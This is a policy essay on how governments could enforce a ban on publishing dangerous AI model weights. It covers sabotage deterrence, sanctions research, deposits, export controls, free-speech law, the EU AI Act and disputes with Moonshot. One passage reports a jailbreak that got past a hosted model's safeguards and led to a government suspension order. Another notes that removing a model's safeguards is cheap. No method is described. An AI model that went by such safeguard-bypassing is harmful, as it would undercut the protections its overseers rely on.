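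Under Article XI, a government that suspects another of cheating first asks for an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If doubts remain, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which can ask technical staff for a report or approve an inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

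The protective actions defined in Article XII include sabotaging an AI project by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Except in emergencies, governments must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. A government that takes a protective action must publicly state the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions for ending it. The other parties promise not to retaliate against measured actions.

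The main difficulty is that the Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, can act only by consensus, so either country can block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. Article XI could therefore lead to sanctions against France or the United Arab Emirates, but not against the two countries most likely to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they think an agreement has to reflect who holds power over AI.

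Article XII doesn't depend on the Council in the same way, because any party with "credible evidence" may act and the Council only reviews the action afterwards. If the United States or China is the suspect, the next step after an exchange of letters is therefore whatever the other government decides to do by itself. The draft justifies such action as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that a training run, let alone the upload of a file, is an armed attack.

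These rules would also need changes to cover model releases. A protective action has to be necessary to prevent a forbidden activity, and it must end when the activity stops. Uploading a model takes hours, so the release would be over before anyone responded, and a protective action could only prevent further releases. An agreement restricting releases would need a separate article that sets penalties for a completed breach and how long they last.

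Under the draft, a government that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and, before it leaves, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It also remains exposed to protective actions. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to achieve. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions.

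### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for enforcing limits on AI by sabotage is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They argue that if one country seemed about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable its project before it was finished, and that expecting this should deter every government from trying. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

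Because nobody can take back published weights, Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international red line against publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist.

Critics have mostly attacked the threat of sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a red line that rivals can monitor, a credible threat and a cost greater than the gain. MIRI thinks MAIM struggles with all of these. Laboratories improve their models gradually, so it would be hard to say when a project had gone too far. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal acknowledges. A ban on releases is easier to monitor, because a release is easy to see.

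Sabotage would probably also delay a project without stopping it, because developers can return to the last version of a model from before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected, according to MIRI. The essay's author has seen several tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other, and the attacks did not halt AI development in any of them, though the author acknowledges that this is a small sample.

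Michael Mazarr, a researcher at the think tank RAND, doubts that governments could carry out the larger attacks. He writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also expects each side to watch the other with near paranoia, which could start a war by mistake. If AI projects became highly resistant to cyberattack, only missile strikes would be left, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that this would be dangerously unstable.

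Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (AI Frontiers) that critics mistake self-defence for aggression. They argue that the country seeking total dominance is the one acting coercively, and that threatening to sabotage its project can be a proportionate response.

For a release agreement, even a delay could be worthwhile. Open models follow closed ones so closely in cyber capabilities that a six-month delay would roughly double the time defenders have to prepare. But the sabotage would have to succeed before training ended, because after that a single hidden copy of the weights would be enough to defeat it. The self-defence argument is also much weaker here, because a model that helps hackers doesn't threaten to put one country in charge of the world. Few governments would believe a threat to bomb a data centre over such a model.

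MIRI would place the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to invest heavily in resilience, such as better cybersecurity and protection for infrastructure. Resilience would still be useful after a dangerous model is out.

### How often sanctions work

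The standard study of sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its second edition (1990) examined 115 cases since 1914. It scored each case from one to four for how far the sender achieved its goal and from one to four for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted nine or more as a success. By this measure, 40 cases (about 35%) succeeded. The third edition (2007) covered 204 cases and found a similar rate of 34%. Sanctions worked about half the time when the goal was modest, such as the release of a prisoner, and about 30% of the time when it was a major change of policy.

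In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 sanctions cases previously counted as successes. He accepted a case only if the target conceded most of what the sender wanted and nothing else explained the concession better. He concluded that force had decided 18 of the cases, the target had never conceded in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. That left five successes out of 115 cases, or about 4%.

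Elliott answered in 1998 that she and her co-authors had never claimed that sanctions achieved their successes alone. Pape's count is therefore closer to the chance that sanctions will work without any military threat behind them, while the original count is closer to the chance that they will help as part of a wider campaign.

Both counts mostly leave out cases in which the target gave way before anyone imposed sanctions. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) examined American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment. Many ended at the threat stage, and these produced larger concessions than the disputes in which the United States imposed sanctions. Later researchers built a database of 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005 that records threats as well as imposed sanctions. Threats may look more effective than they are, though, because governments are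 more likely to make them when they expect the target to yield.

The most relevant study for an AI agreement is probably Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), because it also concerns a dangerous technology. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the United States much more likely to sanction countries seeking nuclear weapons. Miller compared countries from 1950 to 2000 and assembled a data set of American nonproliferation sanctions. He found that after these laws passed, countries that depended heavily on the United States for trade and security were much less likely to start a weapons programme. But sanctions did little to stop programmes already under way, because the countries that still went ahead were mostly isolated and had little to lose.

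Studies of imposed sanctions can understate how well sanctions work because of a *selection effect*. The threat of sanctions stops the governments they would hurt most, so sanctions end up being imposed on those they hurt least. Suppose 100 governments want to publish a restricted model. The threat stops 80 of them, which depend on foreign trade. The other 20 publish anyway and are sanctioned, and four of them then change course. A study of imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 20%, although sanctions or the threat of them had changed the behaviour of 84 governments.

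This example makes Miller's finding look more certain than it is. Countries that depended on the United States often had its military protection too, so they had less need for nuclear weapons. Miller partly addresses this with his histories of South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. A nuclear programme also takes years, which leaves time for warnings, whereas a developer with a finished AI model can publish it in an afternoon. Sanctions would have the best chance of working if the parties announced them long before anyone had such a model. They would be most likely to work on countries that need foreign chips and markets, such as South Korea or the United Arab Emirates, and much less likely to work on China or the United States.

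### Iran and the limits of automatic sanctions

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. The UN suspended its sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto normally blocks sanctions, but under this *snapback* a permanent member could use it only to restore them.

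Britain, France and Germany triggered the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*. Russia and China rejected the procedure. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said the resolution behind the nuclear deal had expired on 18 October 2025 and the Security Council had finished with the matter (Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*). Britain says the sanctions bind every UN member.

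A year later, most of the UN system for supervising the sanctions was still not working. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work, and that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 9 September 2026, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China opposed reviving the committee (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Eight days later, they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate. France suggested that a group of Western countries could do the monitoring instead, as happened after a Russian veto ended UN monitoring of North Korea in 2024.

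The effect of the returned sanctions on Iran is hard to measure because Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and a new war began in 2026. Inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium since the 2025 strikes. The automatic snapback made the legal return of sanctions nearly certain, but each government still had to decide whether to enforce them. If a country does half its trade with states that ignore the sanctions, the penalty is at most about half its intended size, and it may be much smaller because the country can move the rest of its trade to those states.

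### Chips for rare earths

The United States and China have tried economic coercion on each other over technology. In December 2024, after Washington expanded its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment. After Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025, China added controls on seven *rare earths*, a group of metals used in powerful magnets. China refined 91% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024, The National reports, and supplied 99% of the gallium, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*.

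The dispute escalated in October 2025, when Beijing extended its controls to products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. It also added lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software.

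Neither side carried out its largest threats. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month and agreed to a one-year truce. China paused the new controls, and the United States rolled back a recent expansion of its restrictions on Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*. The United States also dropped the 100% tariff and halved another. China had therefore made the United States roll back a technology restriction within weeks by threatening to withhold rare earths that American companies needed.

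The truce was barely in force in late November 2026. On 9 November, China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027. It later extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Exporters still need licences, and China still prohibits sales of these minerals to the American military. American officials complained that China had not fully kept its promises on minerals and farm purchases. On 25 November, the United States announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China reserved the right to respond. A UBS analyst quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) said China had also warned of countermeasures if the United States tightened Chinese access to AI chips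 in overseas data centres.

### Could anyone sanction a great power over a release?

The United States and China could each hurt the other with sanctions, but the cost of retaliation might deter them from doing so. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, an American sanction would cost China 40, would cost the United States 15 in lost trade, and would provoke Chinese retaliation that cost the United States another 20. Washington would then impose the sanction only if deterring future releases was worth more than 35 to it. A sanction a fifth as large might cost the United States about 7 in total, which would make the threat far more credible, but it would cost China only 8.

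The 2025 dispute over trade and chips suggests that both governments back down quickly when the costs become large. Leaders would be angrier and more willing to bear costs than they were then if a model had enabled a deadly attack. But a release that hadn't yet hurt anyone probably wouldn't have that effect, and this is the more likely situation in the weeks when governments have to decide how to respond.

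If the United States violated the agreement, China's controls on mineral exports would be the strongest sanction any country could use. American allies might object to the release, but most of them rely on American chips, cloud services and military protection. An agreement between the two countries would therefore have to rest mainly on each one's interest in keeping it, and on benefits that each could withdraw with little harm to itself. Sanctions would be more useful if Washington and Beijing jointly imposed them on another country, since few countries could do without both markets.

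### Penalties fixed in advance

Governments can try to avoid these calculations by agreeing on a penalty that takes effect without a new political decision. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, a country that exceeded its emission limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. Scott Barrett, an economist, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the rule relied on the offender to punish itself. The offender could postpone the penalty again, negotiate an easier target for the next period or leave. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011.

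In *A Credible Compliance Enforcement System for the Climate Regime* (2012), Jon Hovi, Mads Greaker, Cathrine Hagem and Bjart Holtsmark proposed that each country pay a deposit when it joined a climate agreement and add to it every year. Countries would get their money back if they met their targets and lose some or all of it if they missed them. The other parties would not have to start a trade war to punish a country that missed its targets, because they would already have its money.

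A deposit makes the penalty nearly certain once the parties establish a breach. Take the earlier case of a treaty that holds governments responsible for any release from their territory, with a 55% chance of detection and attribution. If a government would gain the equivalent of $10 billion, an ordinary sanction would have to be about $60 billion, because the others might not impose it. With a deposit, the penalty would be

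$10 billion ÷ 0.55 ≈ $18 billion.

Keeping the deposit in place would cost the government far less than forfeiting it. If the deposit earned one percentage point less than the government paid to borrow the money, the cost would be about $180 million a year.

The treaty would have to delay refunds to countries that withdraw, or a government could leave, collect its deposit and then allow the release. A neutral party would have to hold the money. After Western governments froze Russia's reserves, China would be reluctant to leave $18 billion where they could freeze it. Somebody would still have to declare a breach. An automatic penalty makes that decision more important, so governments will fight harder over it, as they did over whether the Iranian snapback was valid. It would also be hard to put a dollar value on influence or military advantage, which might be most of what a government gained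 from a breach.

The deposit could consist of hardware instead of money. Scher and colleagues mention several options in their notes on withdrawal, though their draft doesn't include them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. Or countries could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them after a withdrawal. These measures are meant to make withdrawal harder, but they could also be used to punish a breach.

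At about $500,000 for 16 H100s, an $18 billion deposit would be roughly 576,000 chips. Losing them would penalize the offender and also leave it with less hardware to train its next model. But chips lose value quickly, and a shutdown switch would be an obvious target for hackers. A government might also use the switch in a crisis unrelated to AI.

A simpler option is to make benefits expire unless both sides renew them. The trade truce already does this, with pauses that end in January 2027 unless they are extended. A release agreement could set a similar deadline for chip sales or lower tariffs, so that after a breach the injured party would only have to let the benefits lapse. Short deadlines would also give both governments regular opportunities to bring unrelated demands into the talks.

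With either a deposit or an expiring benefit, the government would bear the loss, while the company that published the model might keep its profits. A government that could lose $18 billion because of one upload would have a strong reason to make its developers pay for the loss.

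## Penalties for firms that publish or host weights

A government that forfeits a deposit because one of its companies published a model can try to recover the money from the company, but most developers couldn't pay. If a company can pay at most A, the condition for deterring it becomes

G < p × q × min(S, A).

A start-up worth $5 billion with a 27% chance of punishment, as in the first example, faces an expected penalty of about $1.35 billion whether the law sets the fine at $6 billion or $18 billion, because it can't pay more than it is worth. It will publish if it expects to gain more than $1.35 billion. Governments can get around this limit by prosecuting managers, making developers insure themselves or requiring a licence before release. They can also act against the other businesses that help a published model reach its users.

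### What each target can still stop doing

Once copies exist, a government can choose among four targets.

| Target | What it can be made to stop | What continues anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Posting the files, updates and smaller versions | Use of copies already downloaded |
| Platform, such as Hugging Face | Hosting the files and listing them in searches | Sharing through foreign sites and between users |
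| Cloud company | Offering the model as a service | Use on private hardware |
| User | Using the model openly in a business | Private and criminal use |

A platform can recognise an exact copy by its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so to catch altered versions the platform would need fingerprints like those Chen and colleagues developed. Neither method helps with BitTorrent, a system in which users download pieces of a file from each other and no company hosts the whole file.

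Meta's experience in 2023 shows how quickly copies of model weights can spread. It gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them as a torrent. Meta sent copyright complaints to GitHub and Hugging Face, but the weights kept circulating and developers built new models on them. This was one company using copyright law, so it is weak evidence of how a criminal ban would have worked.

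Cloud companies matter most for the largest models. Few people own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so most users depend on a company that runs it for them. A government can easily check whether a cloud company advertises a banned model, but it would have more trouble noticing a customer who rents bare machines and loads the weights privately, because cloud companies normally don't inspect what customers run.

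### US export law stops at publication

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use technology, but its regulations exclude anything *published*, meaning available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website counts as publishing it. A company might therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer, but could post the same file publicly without one.

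In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first controls on model weights. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models to any country if the models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for most destinations. The rule also covered some weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

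None of this applied to published weights, so the rule did nothing to restrain open release. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions made the rule largely symbolic, since every open-weight model qualified automatically. That is too harsh, because the rule could still have stopped a company from quietly selling its best closed weights abroad.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that the administration only issued a press release and told officials not to enforce the rule. The text was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in July 2026, when Commerce was preparing a replacement that would formally rescind it. Until then, Commerce could have revived the controls on closed weights without writing a new rule. Controls on open weights had little support in the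 White House. Kratsios had suggested in August 2025 that the administration opposed them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

US export controls generally exclude published technology, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can make exceptions. It already controls some published encryption software and, under a 2020 rule, files posted online that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS could write a similar exception for weights above a capability threshold. But the standard fines would be a weak deterrent. The export control statute allows a civil penalty of $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. A free download has no price, so the second option would probably not raise the fine. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.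 The prison term would probably worry an American executive far more than the fine.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

The US Commerce Department easily stopped access to two hosted models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In a letter dated 12 June 2026, it required a licence before any foreign national could use them, which led Anthropic to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered even the company's own foreign employees.

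The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* reports that the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow flaw.

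A second letter on 26 June let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. Four days later, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable came back on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

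The legal basis for the order is doubtful. American law treats revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a *deemed export*. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that potential access alone does not count as revealing it, and that the definition excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to a transfer. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* adds that export law deals with the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, and is hard to apply to a service that anyone can call at any time. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to rule.

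One letter cut off two hosted models worldwide within hours, although its authority was contested and Anthropic considered the weakness that prompted it minor. If Anthropic had published the weights three days earlier, the letter would have had almost no effect. The law is harshest on the companies that keep the most control over their models, and it gives developers that fear such an order a reason to publish their weights. Leading American laboratories have strong commercial reasons not to publish, but a smaller company with little revenue from hosting might lack them.

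### Where export controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with open models, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Khawam is a former State Department lawyer who worked on export controls and sanctions.

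Under current law, the best places to enforce a release agreement probably come before publication, and the clearest example is the sale of chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to review exports of H200-class Nvidia chips to China case by case, subject to nine certifications. According to National Law Review, one is a commitment by cloud companies not to transfer weights trained on the chips. A release agreement could similarly require every buyer of advanced chips to promise not to publish covered models trained on them. Commerce could then cut off a buyer that broke the promise, without having to control the published file. But it would need to know which chips trained the model, and the weights do not contain that information.

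Commerce can require a licence to export unpublished weights, but a developer could argue that it needs none to publish them, because publication takes them outside the regulations. An exception like the one for gun files would close this gap. Governments can also set conditions on the research they fund. In 2024, The National Interest's *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI* proposed that the president bar federally funded researchers from publishing certain military algorithms without a waiver from BIS. This would be relatively simple to enforce, but it would not cover privately funded companies.

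After a model is published, enforcement can target only the businesses that host or run it. Applying export law to them would mean checking who downloads each file. Just Security objects that such checks would destroy the open access that makes these models useful, while doing little about domestic misuse. This is a good argument against applying export law to every open model, but it is weaker for a model that has failed a safety test, because the purpose would then be to end open access.

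### Code as speech

American opponents of a ban on publishing weights usually rely on two lawsuits from the 1990s, when the government required licences to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, and Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption code on the internet. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be expression protected by the First Amendment. The panel struck down the licensing scheme as a *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

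The *Bernstein* and *Junger* decisions are narrower than they sound. The *Bernstein* panel said it was not holding that all software is expressive. Its opinion lost its force when the court agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. The *Junger* court sent the case back to a lower court and noted that national security could outweigh the interest in publishing code.

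A third case is less well known in this debate but more helpful to regulators. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued a hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS, a program for removing the copy protection on DVDs. The appeal court accepted that the program was speech, but upheld an order against posting it or knowingly linking to it because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A ban on dangerous weights could rest on the same reasoning, although DeCSS remained easy to find despite the order.

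Weights are also further from ordinary speech than source code is. A programmer can read code to learn how an encryption method works, but nobody can learn how a model works by reading two trillion numbers. Supporters of First Amendment protection for weights answer that weights communicate information to a computer. The Abundance Institute made this argument in comments quoted in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by NTIA, a US government agency. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, though they still regard limits on open release as a form of prior restraint.

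Since the courts have not settled this, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which requires film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and make a prompt court ruling possible. The June letter to Anthropic met none of these conditions. A licensing office that had to rule within 30 days and defend a refusal in court would be slower to stop a release, but its decisions would be more likely to survive a legal challenge.

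A treaty would not remove the First Amendment problem, because American treaties cannot override the Constitution. The same objection could arise if the United States banned a Chinese model. A Chinese company acting abroad has no First Amendment rights, but American users could invoke their right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court has recognised.

### Europe's powers over open models

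The European Union regulates models as products, so it doesn't need to treat publication as an export. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest Chinese training runs so far used about twice that. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork unless they carry systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

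From August 2026, the European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A recall works for a hosted model, but it can't retrieve copies of published weights. It can still force the developer to take down its own page and show European companies that using the model is now legally risky.

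Even the maximum fine may be too low to deter a small developer. The cap is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company the size of Meta could owe billions, while one with a turnover of €300 million would owe at most €15 million. If the smaller company expects a 50% chance of having to pay that amount, it will publish whenever doing so brings in more than €7.5 million. Losing its European customers could cost it far more than €15 million, so for developers of that size, loss of market access is probably the EU's stronger threat.

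The Act can also reach companies that build on a published model. Under the Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a 10²⁵ FLOP model, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of this, so the person most likely to make the model dangerous would not have a developer's duties, although other laws may apply.

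Developers can respond by excluding Europeans from their licences. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. This reduces a developer's exposure to European law, but Europeans can still obtain the files because they circulate elsewhere.

### The accusations against Moonshot

The United States came closest to penalising an open-weight developer in July 2026, over alleged offences unrelated to publishing weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights on 27 July. On 22 July, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale while switching between methods of access to avoid detection. He also said that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to China, and had used such chips in Thailand (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses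 China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*).

Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) notes that Kratsios published no evidence and that Moonshot did not immediately respond. Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the accusations. If the claim about chips is true, location would be no defence. 段 writes in *Kimi K3太強引來調查！白宮控月之暗面違規使用輝達GB300晶片* that BIS had restated in May that its limits on selling advanced processors to Chinese companies also apply outside China.

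The claim about Fable is harder to assess. Hamit reports that some industry experts have questioned whether Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two launches were so close together. The June order left even less time for distillation, since Fable was available for only a few days in June and then for about two weeks before K3 appeared. Distillation of earlier Claude models fits the timetable more easily. Anthropic had previously accused Moonshot of using fraudulent accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with those models.

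Treasury Secretary Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List, whose members can receive American technology only under licence. He said that the administration supported open-source AI but objected to theft. These threats did not deter Moonshot, which published the weights on 27 July as planned (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025, but the company kept publishing weights. American government evaluators judged its GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time, according to National Law Review. The listing may have slowed Z.ai by making chips harder to get, but it did not prohibit the company from posting weights or Americans from downloading them.

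### Punishing a related offence

Prosecutors often charge an offence they can prove instead of the one they care about, as when the US government convicted Al Capone of tax evasion. If a firm that unlawfully released a model also smuggled chips, the smuggling charge has advantages. Prosecutors can prove it with shipping records and witnesses, they don't have to establish how dangerous the model is, and buying chips doesn't raise the free-speech questions that publishing weights can.

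A penalty deters a developer from publishing a model's weights only if publishing increases the penalty the developer expects. Suppose a developer has already trained a model on smuggled chips. It expects a penalty of 20 for that offence whether or not it releases the model, and it would gain 10 from the release. It publishes, because publishing leaves it with −10 and holding back leaves it with −20. To change the decision, the government would have to raise the expected penalty by more than 10 if the developer releases the weights, or lower it by more than 10 if the developer keeps them private.

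A developer that bought its chips legally and collected its own training data would face no penalty, even if its model were more dangerous. If the United States relaxed its chip controls in a trade deal, it would lose the substitute offence for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China would also regard American punishment of Chinese firms over chips as economic rivalry, particularly when the evidence is secret.

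Related offences are therefore more useful as a supplement to a direct penalty for release. An agreement could require each government to punish a covered release under its own law, with a heavier sentence if the developer also used smuggled chips or stolen outputs. The main penalty would then come from the developer's home government, which has far more power over the company than a foreign government does. Companies in countries that stay outside the agreement need separate treatment.

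### Does an imperfect ban help?

Opponents of restrictions commonly argue that nobody could enforce a ban on published weights. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who expects such a ban to stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad download the files. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* cites its technology editor's similar view that software can't be stopped at the border and that better defences are the answer.

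MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse material even though none of these bans is complete. Most people who want a model get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or use it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. A ban would push the model onto the dark web, where ordinary firms would not use it. He supports a ban only for models that have failed a safety assessment, and calls a general ban on open models a terrible idea.

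Both positions can be right, because they concern different users. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If a ban deters 700 of them, the chance falls to about 26%. If the danger instead comes from 50 skilled groups, each with a 2% chance, and all of them can find a torrent, the risk is about 64% with or without the ban. A ban after release would therefore mostly reduce fraud, harassment and other misuse by people of ordinary ability, and would have the least effect on state agencies and organised criminals.

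Penalizing firms that publish or host weights would also deprive many defenders of the model. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Small companies obey the law and often have no substitute, and in Commey's model, withholding can favour attackers under those conditions. Nearly half of the start-up founders in a survey cited in the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* used open-weight models in their products. The Atlantic Council also asks what would happen to a Chinese model that an American company had improved, or to a version hosted in Europe. It would rather have governments punish harmful conduct than prohibit code, but that approach leaves the worst harms unaddressed until somebody has caused them.

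A hosting ban also reduces developers' incentive to publish, an effect the debate tends to overlook. Developers publish to win users, attract investors and get other companies to run their models, and they need platforms and cloud companies for all of this. If a developer knows that every major host will refuse a covered model, it gains much less by publishing. Suppose its gain, G, falls from 10 to 4. At a 27% chance of punishment, the penalty needed to deter it falls from about 37 to about 15. The ban would have this effect even though it could never remove every copy, but it wouldn't influence somebody who publishes on principle or wants to cause harm.

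The United States cannot achieve this alone, since a Chinese developer could still use Chinese hosts. An agreement that included China could cover Hugging Face, Alibaba's model repository ModelScope, and the leading cloud companies of both countries. The parties would have to agree in advance on which models to exclude and how quickly hosts must act, because if a platform waits a week for a government's decision, thousands of people will usually have the file already.

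## Discouraging investment in decentralized training

A project that trains a model over the internet can spread its hardware across dozens of countries, but it still needs money for chips, electricity and engineers. Investors and currency exchanges are easier to find than hundreds of anonymous machines, so governments might slow such projects by cutting off their funding. No government appears to restrict investment in decentralized training specifically. The closest precedent is an American programme that restricts investment in Chinese technology.

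### What governments would discourage

Most uses of decentralized training are harmless. Hospitals can use similar methods to train a shared model without pooling patients' records, and large companies use them to link their own data centres. A ban on funding the method would impede all of this work and would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in a single building.

A narrower rule would ban financing any project that plans either to train a model above the agreed compute threshold without registering the run or to publish weights that the agreement restricts. "Financing" would have to include cryptocurrency and loaned hardware as well as cash, since otherwise a fund could rent 10,000 chips and lend them to the project.

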